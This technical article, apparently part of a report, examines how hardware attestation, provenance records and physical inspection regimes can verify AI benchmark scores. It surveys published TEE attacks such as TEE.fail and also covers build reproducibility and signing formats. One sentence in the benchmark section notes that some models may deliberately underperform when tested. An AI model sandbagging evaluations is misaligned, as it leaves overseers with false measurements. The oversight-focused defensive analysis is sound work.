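If the program in the enclave sends each answer to a grading model at an online service, the attestation proves only which verdict the service returned. The service operator could change the grader between one company's test and another's. The operator would also see the answers and could guess some of the secret questions from them.

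The evaluator can avoid this by loading the grader into the enclave and binding its hash, instructions and settings to the score, as with the model under test. If the two models don't fit in memory together, the program can encrypt and store the answers, then load the grader. The grader could also run in its own enclave, with an attestation that includes the hash of the answers it received.

A hash can identify a grading model but not a human grader. An evaluator that relies on human graders, as AVERI did, could sign each verdict and have a second group grade a sample without seeing the first group's verdicts. Readers would then learn how often the graders disagree. They should also have this information about a grading model.

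### The developer may repeat the test

Each repeat of an evaluation produces another valid attestation quote, so a developer can choose among runs with slightly different scores. Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% in its three set-ups, and they attribute the differences to random sampling of the answers.

In this protocol, the enclave publishes an attestation as soon as it starts, so a log would show when a run started but produced no result. But this first entry identifies only the software and a key, because the enclave receives the model later. A reader could see that a result was missing but not which model it was for. The developer should therefore have to register the model's hash before the enclave starts.

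The double-blind procedure gives stronger protection, because the enclave runs only with the evaluator's approval and the developer never has the questions. If the developer hosts the enclave and switches it off halfway, the evaluator will notice. The evaluator would still have to publish the number of runs, including interrupted ones, and use new questions for any retest. The developer can prepare with AILuminate's 12,000 public practice prompts per language, but this does little harm if the official score comes from a single run on private prompts.

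### The benchmark may be a poor measure

Attestation does not make a bad test a better measure. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate does not mean a model is safe, only that the test revealed no critical weakness. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, so the prompts differ from what real users type. MLCommons also expects considerable variance from the choice of prompts and from errors in automatic grading. Some models may deliberately underperform when tested, and the enclave would accurately record their misleading answers.

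Keeping the questions secret makes a bad benchmark harder to notice, because only a few people can check the answer key for errors. The hash confirms that two models faced the same questions, but not that the questions are good. An evaluator could publish the questions after retiring them, so that outsiders could check them against the hash and look for mistakes.

To learn whether a score predicts anything, researchers have to compare it with how the model behaves in real use. Evaluators can also look beyond the model's answers. The tool that Pour Demain ran inside its enclave lets an auditor examine a model's internal activity while the weights stay secret. An overhead of about a third is acceptable for a test that lasts a few hours.

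## What hardware attestation still takes on trust

An attestation quote supports a score only together with several assumptions, and the verifier can't check most of them from the quote. Suppose the team shows a reviewer a quote that covers the released model, the official 200 questions and a score of 84.0%. To conclude that the model really got 84.0%, the reviewer has to accept that:

1. The manufacturer kept its signing keys safe and used them honestly.
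2. The processor's firmware, the built-in software that runs the protection, has no flaw that lets somebody forge a quote.
3. Nobody with physical access to the machine extracted its keys or altered its memory.
4. The measured program does what its name suggests.
5. Nothing changed the program after it started.
6. The reviewer compared the quote with the right reference values.

The model really scores 79.0%, so unless this was a lucky run, at least one of the six is false.

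### Physical access to the machine

Chip makers designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator guards the building and the customer mainly has to fear malicious software. But a trainer often owns the machine that produces the training record, and then the person who can open the server also has a motive to falsify the score. Chantasantitam and colleagues, who designed PAL\*M, exclude physical attacks from their security claims, including memory attacks and GPU swaps. Such exclusions are common, and for years they seemed harmless because people thought the attacks needed a specialised laboratory.

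In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that need physical access but only cheap equipment. The costs and results below come from KU Leuven, a Belgian university whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM; *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026); and, for WireTap, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

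| Attack | Equipment cost | Intel processors affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | 3rd-generation Xeon | Data from protected memory, on both Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | 3rd-generation Xeon | A key for signing false SGX quotes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 | A key for signing false SGX and TDX quotes, and secrets from a protected AMD virtual machine |

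An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted their key from a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign any report on any computer, without a TEE. They forged a quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

A team that did this to one of its own servers could sign a quote containing the measurement of the approved evaluation program, the hash of the official questions, the hash of the released model and the hash of 0.840. All the reviewer's comparisons would succeed, even though the team had not run the evaluation.

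TEE.fail also undermined GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU jobs with no protection. They relied on the forged Intel evidence and didn't need to break the GPU. A GPU can attest that its confidential mode is on, but the verifier depends on the processor's quote to know that this GPU did the work.

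#### The manufacturers' replies

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. On the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) writes that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access and does not protect against altered or replayed memory. An optional feature on newer processors adds some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

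Manufacturers sometimes fix problems that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access, and AMD released new firmware against it in December 2025. The 2025 memory attacks are harder to fix because the weakness is in the encryption hardware, and Intel has indicated that no update can change that on existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. It protected at most 512 MB of memory, compared with 1 TB for the server version. A language model with eight billion weights needs about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, far more than the older version could protect.

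Intel and AMD never promised to protect a machine from its owner. That is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, but it means a laboratory can't use an attestation quote from its own server room to prove that it hasn't tampered with its logs.

#### Vouching for the location

The usual remedy is to require evidence of where the processor is, which a standard quote does not contain. According to the forum post, a quote from a hosting company's server looks the same as one from an attacker's garage. Intel has specified a "platform ownership endorsement", in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools to use it had not shipped when the post appeared. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes technical evidence that a virtual machine runs in a data centre. A project of the same name has so far used human witnesses to confirm,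 one processor at a time, that a given provider controls it. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch that the machine is in a secure place.

Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter rule of accepting only listed processors known to be in secure locations. This would suit a benchmark. A conference could list a few machines at a university or cloud company and reject quotes from any others. A team submitting a model could still evaluate it in private, but on a machine the team can't physically open.

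All of these remedies bring back trust in people, which hardware attestation was supposed to reduce. How much this matters depends on who might be bribed or coerced. KU Leuven points out that maintenance staff or a government could get the necessary access, and that the attack leaves no trace. The forum post answers that large data centres have armed guards and biometric locks, so an attack would involve several people who might reveal it. For a benchmark score, the forum post's argument seems stronger. Few companies would bribe or coerce a data centre's staff to gain five points on a 200-question benchmark, though a company could open a server it owns without accomplices.

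#### Side channels

A side channel reveals a secret indirectly, for instance through a program's running time or power use. Chantasantitam and colleagues acknowledge that side channels are common and can leak keys, and leave them to other defences, such as software whose running time doesn't depend on secret data. Side channels threaten secrecy more directly than they threaten the truth of a score. Someone who learns the benchmark questions this way can train a model on them but can't change the result of the current evaluation. If the leaked secret is a signing key, though, the attacker can forge results.

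### Flaws in the firmware

Some attacks on TEEs use only software, so whoever controls a rented machine can carry them out remotely. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one called Fabricked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, Fabricked gave a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of protected AMD virtual machines, let the host forge attestation reports, and worked every time.

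Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with firmware updates. An attestation report includes the firmware version, so a verifier can require one that contains the fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum version for each series of server processors. AMD released the fixes in November and December 2025, several months before the researchers publicly disclosed the flaw.

A newly discovered flaw also casts doubt on old records. Suppose the team presents a quote from an AMD server and says the quote dates from June 2025. Somebody may have exploited the flaw at the time, or the team may have forged the quote last week on a machine with old firmware. If a public log received the quote in June 2025, the verifier can rule out the recent forgery but not the earlier exploit. Teams that want their quotes to remain useful should therefore have them timestamped immediately.

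In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP derive their signing keys. This lets an attacker forge reports for any firmware version, so version checks don't help on those chips. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw that was already public. A cautious verifier should reject all reports from that generation, whatever firmware version they show.

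For Intel's TDX, the trusted parts include the processor hardware, the TDX module and the program that loads it. Each has its own security version number, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). That assessment did not cover the quoting enclave, which signs the final quote. Expert review of one component is useful, but a forger needs only one weak component, which may be one the reviewers left out.

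### From source code to measurement

A measurement is a hash, so it identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. To find that out, someone has to read the source code, build the program from it, and check that the build's measurement matches the one in the quote. If nobody does the build and the comparison, the team can publish the source of a correct evaluation program, run a version that adds five points to the score, and give out that version's measurement as the reference value.

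The check works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. Many ordinary builds aren't, because the file may include the build time or the name of the build folder, and a change in either one changes the hash.

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tested how often outsiders can do this. They took 95 projects from a public list of SGX software and 21 products from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces; one project appeared in both. They rebuilt whatever they could and asked the developers for help when a rebuild failed.

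| Result | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Examined | 115 |
| Offered both source code and a reference to compare with | 27 |
| Matched, using public instructions | 7 |
| Matched, with the developers' help | 3 |
| Not reproducible | 105 |

The headline figure of 91% combines two problems. Eighty-eight deployments could not be tested because the source code or the reference was missing. (That is 77%, although the abstract gives 80%.) Of the 27 that Wilde and colleagues could test, 17 failed. A failed rebuild doesn't show that the developers hid anything, but users still have to rely on the developers' word, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

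Most of the causes Wilde and colleagues could identify were mundane. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework matched once the developers revealed the folder they had built it in. Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs in SGX, was documented for one version of Linux, but its official release had been built on another. The blockchain platform Secret Network signs its SGX software with an undisclosed key, so outsiders can't reproduce it. The operating system in the double-blind Gemini pilot had a similar problem.

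Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools designed for reproducible builds matched, compared with three of the 57 that didn't specify their build system. None of the 31 academic projects could be reproduced, and only one provided a reference. This result is discouraging because most systems for attesting machine learning are academic prototypes, though researchers have less reason than companies to polish a release.

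The sample provides little evidence about TDX, the technology behind PAL\*M and the Gemini pilot. It included only three TDX deployments. None of them was reproducible, and only one had enough material to test.

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX software. Ten said they neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility during development, and one of the 12 described it as an assumption rather than a feature.

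A benchmark's organisers could avoid most of this trouble by publishing one evaluation image for everyone, built with suitable tools, and having two or three outside groups rebuild it, so that reviewers wouldn't have to repeat the work for each paper. Wilde and colleagues also mention a proposal to build the program inside a TEE, which then signs the hash of the result. The verifier then doesn't have to rebuild the program, but does have to trust this second TEE.

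#### Who supplies the reference values

A correct measurement doesn't help a reviewer who compares it with the wrong reference value. If the team supplies both the quote and the reference values, the reviewer learns only that the two match. The reference values should come from outside the team. For instance, the benchmark's organisers could supply the values for the evaluation program and the test questions.

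Most readers will rely on a verification service to make these comparisons and return a signed verdict. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that readers must then also trust the service's software. That software has to read a different evidence format for each type of hardware, usually through add-ons that run with the service's full privileges. The party being checked supplies the evidence, so a bug in one add-on could let a dishonest trainer take over the service and falsify its verdicts for every type of hardware.

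In TrustMee, the evidence comes with its own checking program, or a pointer to one. The verification service runs that program in a sandbox and includes its hash in the signed verdict. A trainer could send a checking program that approves everything, so the reader has to compare the hash with an approved one. The sandbox limits the damage a faulty checking program can do, but the reader has to rely on one more reference value being correct.

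### Changes after launch

A quote normally covers the software present when the protected machine started. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) likewise defines attestation on current Intel and NVIDIA systems as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. Later events can change the result without changing the measurement.

Suppose the approved evaluation program downloads the answer key from a web address after it starts. On Monday it downloads the official key, and the model scores 79.0%. By Tuesday somebody has changed ten of the key's answers to match the model's mistakes, and the model scores 84.0%. The attestation quotes from the two runs have the same launch measurement, because the key was downloaded after launch.

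A well-designed program prevents this by hashing whatever it loads and including the hashes in the quote, as PAL\*M does with models and datasets. TDX also has five measurement registers, four of which the software can update as it runs. But a verifier also needs a reference value to compare each of these measurements against. When Wilde and colleagues rebuilt a newer version of Secret Network's software for TDX, the launch measurement and one of the other four registers matched the official release. The other three didn't, and the developers never explained why.

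The launch measurement may also not cover everything the host supplies at start-up. The forum post reports that Google's cloud gives protected virtual machines hardware tables containing executable code, but publishes no signed reference values for them. Researchers showed in 2025 that a malicious host could use such tables to run its own code inside a protected virtual machine.

Hashing files doesn't reveal attacks on a running program. A trainer supplies the model file and could design it to trigger a bug in the loading code. The file could then take control of an approved program that the processor has already measured. The trainer would run some risk, because the quote includes the file's hash and an investigator could later ask to see the file.

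Control-flow attestation is meant to detect such a takeover. It records the path a program takes through its code, and a verifier checks whether the approved program could have taken that path. If the evaluation program jumps from loading the model straight to printing a score, the record will show it. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues made one such scheme work with their verifier, and note that standard verification software doesn't support this kind of evidence. *WarpGuard* (2026) proposes control-flow attestation for programs that run partly on a GPU, as nearly all language models do. Even a perfect record of the path can miss altered data, because a program that counts correct answers takes the same path whether the model's weights are genuine or somebody has changed them in memory.

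### Cloud providers in several roles

Moving the evaluation to a cloud provider's data centre keeps the trainer away from the hardware. But the provider may own the machine, write the software that starts it, and run the service that checks the attestation. The forum post compares the three largest providers:

| Provider | What the evidence shows | What the customer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
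| Google Cloud | A genuine Intel processor, running start-up firmware that Google signed | What the firmware does, since its source code isn't public, and that the machine is in Google's data centre |
| Microsoft Azure | A Microsoft signature that the machine is in Azure | That the software layer which Microsoft puts beneath the customer's system matches its published source code |
| Amazon Nitro | One document, signed by Amazon | Amazon, for everything, since there is no hardware memory encryption of the Intel or AMD kind |

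The post's author works for a company that depends on TEEs and wants alternatives to the large providers, but the complaints are specific and mostly easy to check. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie quotes to its own machines, and its separate Confidential Space service already issues tokens signed by Google. The table also applies to the Attestable Audits prototype, which ran on Nitro, so its attestations rely on Amazon's word that an Amazon machine ran the declared audit.

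Large evaluations that run on several GPUs require more trust in the provider. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined NVIDIA's B300 systems, in which several customers can share the network that connects the GPUs. A customer can verify that the processor is genuine, that each GPU is in confidential mode, and that the network appears healthy. The customer can't yet get attested evidence of the software that manages this network, its configuration, or its routing tables, all of which belong to the host.

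Most trainers can tolerate this reliance on the cloud provider, because the provider has as little to gain from falsifying a customer's score as a company that hosts training records. The reliance becomes a problem when the provider is also the trainer, as in the Gemini pilot, or has a large investment in the trainer. If Google attests a score for its own model using its own cloud, firmware and verification service, the result is close to self-reporting, although it leaves a signed record that could later be used as evidence against the company.

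A verifier can reduce the dependence by repeating the evaluation with different providers. When three providers run the same program on the same model and questions, a false score goes undetected only if all three cheat in the same way. If each has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that all three are dishonest is 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

But repetition makes secrets less safe, as the forum post points out. If each of the three providers has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A dishonest provider could try to copy the weights or the questions. Repetition therefore works well for public models and benchmarks, but poorly when both sides have something to hide. The providers should also use processors from different manufacturers, because a single flaw in Intel's design could falsify all three results.

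### Trust in the chip makers

Critics of hardware attestation are right that it only moves trust from the trainer to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. A manufacturer that misused its keys could sign a false attestation quote that no verifier could tell from a real one. A forum post speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for every processor they sell, and that a government could secretly order them to hand the keys over, but it offers no evidence that this has happened.

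Defenders of hardware attestation can reply that the chip maker has less reason to cheat than the trainer does. The trainer gains directly from five extra points on a leaderboard, while Intel gains almost nothing from them and would endanger a product it sells to banks and governments if it forged a quote. Investors trust an accounting firm partly for the same reason, since its whole business is worth more than any one client's fee. The argument is a little weaker for NVIDIA, which releases its own language models and sells hardware to the companies whose models compete on the leaderboards.

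The reply seems right about the manufacturers' motives. But in the failures of 2025 and 2026, outsiders obtained keys or forged reports because of design choices and mistakes, and no manufacturer signed a false statement on purpose. A dishonest trainer could do the same without the manufacturer's help, so even a verifier who is quite sure that Intel is honest may have little reason to believe a quote from a machine in the trainer's office.

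Relying on a few manufacturers also means many records can become unreliable at once, whereas one trainer's lie makes one score false. Chuang and colleagues write that their results affect nearly all commercially available server TEEs, so a single discovery weakened the evidence from a very large number of machines on the same day.

For a published benchmark score, moving trust to the chip maker is an improvement as long as the trainer has no physical access to the machine. The benefit is lost when the manufacturer, or a government with power over it, has a stake in the result, as is normal between rival countries. An American or Chinese inspector has little reason to accept a signature from the other country's chip maker as proof of what a laboratory there trained.

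### Guards and inspectors in place of trusted chips

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is a draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It is written for a hypothetical agreement between countries such as the United States and China, with rules like reporting every model during training or deploying only approved ones. Each side assumes the other's government and companies are working together to cheat or steal secrets, and neither has to trust a chip the other made.

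The system, whose network taps came up earlier as a way to observe a run from outside, works in four steps:

1. Taps on the data centre's cables record the traffic of the AI hardware. Each tap consists of several simple devices from different supply chains, which compute the same hashes and check each other.
2. The inspecting side receives only signed hashes. The data stays with the owner, inside the building.
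3. Later, the inspectors pick a random sample of the hashes, and the owner has to produce the matching data.
4. The data goes into an isolated room, where computers rerun the sampled work and release an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work used an approved model.

Physical security replaces the chip maker's signature. Guards, cameras and sensors continuously monitor the wiring of the taps, any suspicious radio or sound signals, and who enters the building and which devices they touch. Inspectors randomly check other parts, such as seals and the simple analog components that control where data can flow. They never trust the other side's chips, even after inspecting them, because nobody can reliably prove that an advanced chip has no hidden functions.

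Cankaya argues that the system doesn't have to stop every violation, since a country that signed the agreement wants to avoid getting caught. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × C > G,

where p is the chance of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the gain from cheating. If getting caught would cost a country 50 times what it could gain, any chance of detection above 2% is enough. The same reasoning applies to companies that publish benchmark scores, though they may expect a much milder punishment.

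A mismatched hash can also come from a software bug or a random hardware error. If inspectors excuse every mismatch, a cheater can blame malfunctions, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will destroy the agreement. Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn which errors normally occur, and agreeing in advance on how to investigate the rest. A cheater could also rehearse an attack in secret on a copy of the equipment, although the attack would still have to defeat every layer of the real system at once.

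Nobody has built the proposed design, and Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections. The design aims to keep the cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, using parts already on the market, but no measurements support those figures yet. Guards and inspectors would be far too expensive for an ordinary benchmark result, where using a listed machine in somebody else's data centre gives most of the benefit. They make more sense for a few very large data centres, where the owner already pays for guards and the other side would mainly need permission to send its own.

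## Provenance: linking data, runs, models and published scores

An attestation quote covers a single event. A quote from an evaluation can show that certain weights scored 84.0% on the official questions, but not what data the weights were trained on or whether the team released those same weights. To check those things, a verifier needs records of the other steps and a way to confirm that the records belong together.

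Provenance is the documented chain from data and code through runs to a model and its published scores. A verifier can check this chain if the hash of each step's output matches the hash of the next step's input, and if a named party or hardware device that the verifier trusts signs each step's record.

### A chain for one score

Suppose that the team works honestly and its model scores 79.0%. The records might look like this, with each hash cut to four characters. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights.)

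| Step | Inputs | Output | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | None | Training text, 3fa1 | The dataset's publisher |
| Training run | Training text, 3fa1; training code, 90c2 | Checkpoint, 7b4e | A processor in a cloud data centre |
| Evaluation | Checkpoint, 7b4e; 200 questions, d508; scoring program, 61ef | 0.790 | A processor in a cloud data centre |
| Release | Checkpoint, 7b4e | Downloadable model, 7b4e | The team |

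A verifier downloads the model, hashes it and gets 7b4e. The evaluation record lists 7b4e as an input, so its score belongs to this model. The training record lists 7b4e as its output and 3fa1 as an input, which leads back to the dataset. If the team publishes a score of 84.0% for the model, anyone who looks up the evaluation record will find 0.790 instead.

The code, the questions and the scoring program have no records of their own here. S is the set of hashes that a verifier accepts without a supporting record. The chain is complete if every input hash is either in S or the output of an earlier record. In the table, S contains 90c2, d508 and 61ef, and the benchmark's organisers could remove the last two by signing them.

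A complete chain can still attach a score to the wrong model. For example, a team might evaluate a model at 84.0%, then compress it for release and sign a record of the compression. Every hash would match, but the score would be for the larger model rather than the released one. The verifier therefore has to check that the team evaluated the released model itself.

Following a chain backwards from a score also leads only to that score's ancestors. If the team evaluated 7b4e twenty times, the other nineteen records have 7b4e as an input too, but the published record doesn't link to them. A verifier could search a transparency log for every record with 7b4e as an input, but would find only those the team logged.

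### An unrecorded fine-tune

Now suppose the team trains 7b4e a little further on the benchmark questions without recording this step. The new weights have the hash c913 and score 84.0%. The team evaluates c913 on an attested machine and releases it.

| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 3fa1, 90c2 | 7b4e |
| No record | Unknown | c913 |
| Evaluation | c913, d508, 61ef | 0.840 |
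| Release | c913 | c913 |

Both hardware signatures are valid, and both records are true. But no record before the evaluation lists c913 as its output, and a verifier can't tell from two hashes how the two sets of weights are related. The verifier knows that the released model scores 84.0%, but has no evidence about what it was trained on.

A hash mismatch could have an innocent cause, because converting the weights to another file format changes the hash as completely as fine-tuning does. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore tells producers to re-sign a model after every change, including fine-tuning and compression.

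The team could also fill the gap with a record it signs itself, listing a harmless dataset as the input and c913 as the output, and all the hashes would match. Whether the verifier should accept the chain depends on who may sign a training step. If the trainer's own signature is enough, this part of the chain is self-reported. If the verifier requires attested hardware and an approved program, that program hashes the data it reads, so the benchmark questions appear among the inputs.

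### Declared lineage in tracking tools

Tracking tools can draw a similar chain, usually called lineage, but it includes only the inputs that a run's script declares. Suppose the fine-tuning script reads the 200 questions from a folder but declares only the training text. The diagram then has an arrow to c913 from the training text but none from the questions. It looks complete, whereas the signed chain at least has a visible gap.

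*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes records in W&B, Neptune and the workflow tool Kubeflow Pipelines as typically unauthenticated and less suitable for establishing trust in a pipeline. LakeFS, a version-control system for data, tracks changes to a dataset but, according to the paper, doesn't help outsiders verify where the data came from.

Declared lineage is useful inside a team, for instance to find every model that used a dataset with a newly discovered fault. An auditor can use it as a list of things to check.

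### What each signer states

Software developers had to deal with this problem before machine learning teams did, and most of the record formats come from them. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare training data to the libraries a program depends on, training code to source code, the training run to the build that turns source code into a finished program, and the trained model to that program. Applied to the running example, the formats differ mainly in what the signer claims:

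| Format | Claim |
|---|---|
| in-toto statement | Any claim about a file with a given hash |
| SLSA provenance | "This system made 7b4e from 3fa1 with the code 90c2" |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | "7b4e is the model that we published" |
| C2PA credential | "c913 has these ingredients" |

#### in-toto and SLSA

An in-toto statement makes a claim (the predicate) about a file identified by its name and hash (the subject). The download page for *TRACE v0.1* (2026), a record format for AI agents, includes a statement about the TRACE software package. Its subject is the package file with its SHA-256 hash, and its predicate names the automated GitHub workflow that published the file. The statement shows where the file came from, but not whether the code works.

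The in-toto framework lets a project's owner specify who may carry out each step and the order of the steps. A benchmark's organisers could use it to reject any chain of signed steps in which the model's trainer also signed the evaluation.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) gives developers graded advice on protecting their builds and a standard format for build records. A record lists the inputs, the process and the output. Its value depends on who controls the build system that issues it.

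#### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

A released model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the settings and the tokenizer. OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, hashes each file and signs the list of hashes, so a user who needs only some of the files can check just those.

Publishers can use their own long-term keys or get a temporary one through Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe how Sigstore works:

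1. The publisher's computer generates a new pair of keys.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for instance at Google or Microsoft.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to this account. It typically expires within minutes.
4. The publisher signs the model's hash and sends the signature and certificate to a transparency log.
5. The publisher no longer needs the private key.

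Someone who takes over the publisher's account can sign as the publisher, even though there is no long-term key to steal. The real publisher could spot the forgery in the log, but only if someone there is monitoring it. This risk is real on model hubs. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which attackers could have used to upload models under other people's names.

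Signing itself takes little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights in 1.5 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The version with 405 billion weights took 32 minutes because its files were far larger than the machine's memory, and hashing took all but 0.6 seconds of that time. They acknowledge that a signature on a model gives users no information about how the publisher produced the model.

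#### C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed its format to trace photographs and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the format to models and datasets. Each file gets a signed credential that lists its ingredients. For a fine-tuned model, these are the base model and the fine-tuning data. A team can also give every checkpoint a credential that lists the previous checkpoint and the training data, so that later versions can be traced back to a shared ancestor.

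In the running example, an honest credential for c913 would list 7b4e and the benchmark questions, but the signer chooses what to list. The guidance suggests that people could analyse the credentialed training and test sets to prove that nobody cherry-picked them. This could reveal overlaps or odd differences between the sets, but not what the publisher discarded before hashing them.

The format also needs careful software. In the guidance's example, a model's two files and its training dataset all have the same hash, evidently a placeholder, so software that checked the hashes would reject the example.

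### A signed model card

A model card is a document that describes a model, its intended uses and its test results. Once the publisher has signed it, nobody can change a reported score from 79.0% to 84.0% without detection, but the score may have been false when it was signed, as with any signed record.

CoSAI distinguishes claims about a file's integrity, its provenance, and its properties, such as a benchmark score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The team could thus sign the claim that 7b4e scores 84.0%. The signature would show only that the team made the claim, so CoSAI goes too far when it writes that users who have decided to trust the signer and checked the signature "can believe the information contained in the attestation".

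If a claim turns out to be false, CoSAI expects users to trust the signer less in future. That may deter a company with a reputation to protect, provided somebody discovers the lie, but it does little to deter a publisher with a new account.

Signing a card that reports a false score seems more likely to expose a team to liability than to protect it, since the signed card would be evidence against the team. CoSAI, however, suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails.

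A claim is more credible when the party signing it has less to gain. CoSAI's scheme lets other parties attach their own signed claims to a model, so a benchmark's organisers could run the evaluation and sign the 79.0% score themselves. CoSAI also recommends signing the model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between.

### Atlas: records, a log and trusted hardware

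Spoczynski and colleagues, who work at Intel, designed Atlas to cover a model's whole history, from preparing the data to deployment. Whoever runs a step, such as a cloud company, installs an Atlas client beside the program, which runs in a trusted execution environment. Each step then works as follows:

1. The client hashes the inputs and has a verification service check their signatures, their expected hashes and their history.
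2. The program runs, and the client records its settings and what it does to the inputs.
3. The client hashes the output and signs a record with a key generated inside the trusted environment.
4. The record includes the hashes of the records behind its inputs, and the client sends it to a transparency log.

Including the earlier records' hashes makes the chain harder to alter than matching file hashes alone does. Suppose somebody replaces the training record with a false one that lists another dataset but the same output, 7b4e. The file hashes still match, but the evaluation record contains the hash of the original training record, which exposes the replacement.

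The Atlas prototype uses Intel's TDX, stores its records in C2PA's format, and keeps them in an extended version of Sigstore's log. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it on two pipelines, one fine-tuning BERT, a language model, and the other fine-tuning a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, and storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary and don't give the running times behind them. They based their security analysis on the design and did not attempt any attacks.

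For convenience, the prototype puts the verification service inside the client, so the machine that produces the records also checks them. An outside verifier would want to run a separate copy. The verifier also has to decide how far back to check, because a policy that stopped at the evaluation would miss the unrecorded fine-tune.

Atlas's threat model assumes that the log's operator is honest and has the correct reference hashes, and it excludes physical attacks. GPU attestation was only partly supported, and Spoczynski and colleagues left support for training across several machines to future work. The prototype therefore isn't yet suitable for training large language models.

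### Removing the build operator

In an ordinary signed build, whoever runs the build system often also controls the signing key. That operator could slip extra code into a program and sign a record that names the clean source. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a build system that avoids this by giving the operator no signing key.

Kettle builds ordinary software and doesn't train models. But the scoring program in the running example is ordinary software, and a verifier needs to connect its hash, 61ef, to source code that somebody has read. A Kettle build would go like this:

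1. The benchmark's organisers name a commit of the source code and send a random number.
2. The operator's machine starts a protected virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor, which measures the software in it, including Kettle.
3. Kettle fetches the source and the libraries it needs. It stops if a library's hash differs from the one that the project specified.
4. Kettle builds the program, hashes it, and writes a SLSA record inside an in-toto statement.
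5. Kettle puts the hash of this record and the random number into a field of the processor's attestation report. The processor signs the report, and its signature thereby covers the record.

The verifier no longer has to trust the build operator, the cloud provider's administrators, or whoever stores and distributes the program. It must still trust the chip maker, which also supplies the firmware. It must also trust the source repository and package registries, but only to deliver the exact versions named in the record. Arko and Asad exclude physical attacks, so the verifier must also trust anyone who can open the machine.

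Kettle also avoids much of the difficulty that Wilde and colleagues found with rebuilding attested software, because outsiders have to reproduce only Kettle's own image, once per release, and can then check any program built with it by comparing hashes. Arko and Asad say that this "proves identity, not intent". For example, the record will correctly identify the source commit even if the code in it adds five points to every score.

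Kettle runs in the same virtual machine as a project's build scripts. An earlier system, by Hugenroth and colleagues, puts a sandbox between the build scripts and the program that records them, so that a hostile script can't interfere with the recording. Arko and Asad plan to add a sandbox to Kettle. A version of Kettle for model training would need one from the start, because whoever trains the model also writes the training script.

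### TRACE and records of AI agents

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it was taking over TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, contributed the specification after developing it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. CoSAI hosts the technical work.

TRACE defines a signed record of an AI agent at work. The example record in *TRACE v0.1* contains:

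- the model's name, version and weights hash
- the type of processor and the measurement of the software
- the hash of the policy that restricts the agent, and whether the system enforces it
- the confidentiality class of the data
- the hash of the agent's tool calls, and how many there were
- the hash of a build record and its SLSA level
- a verifier's verdict and a link to a public log

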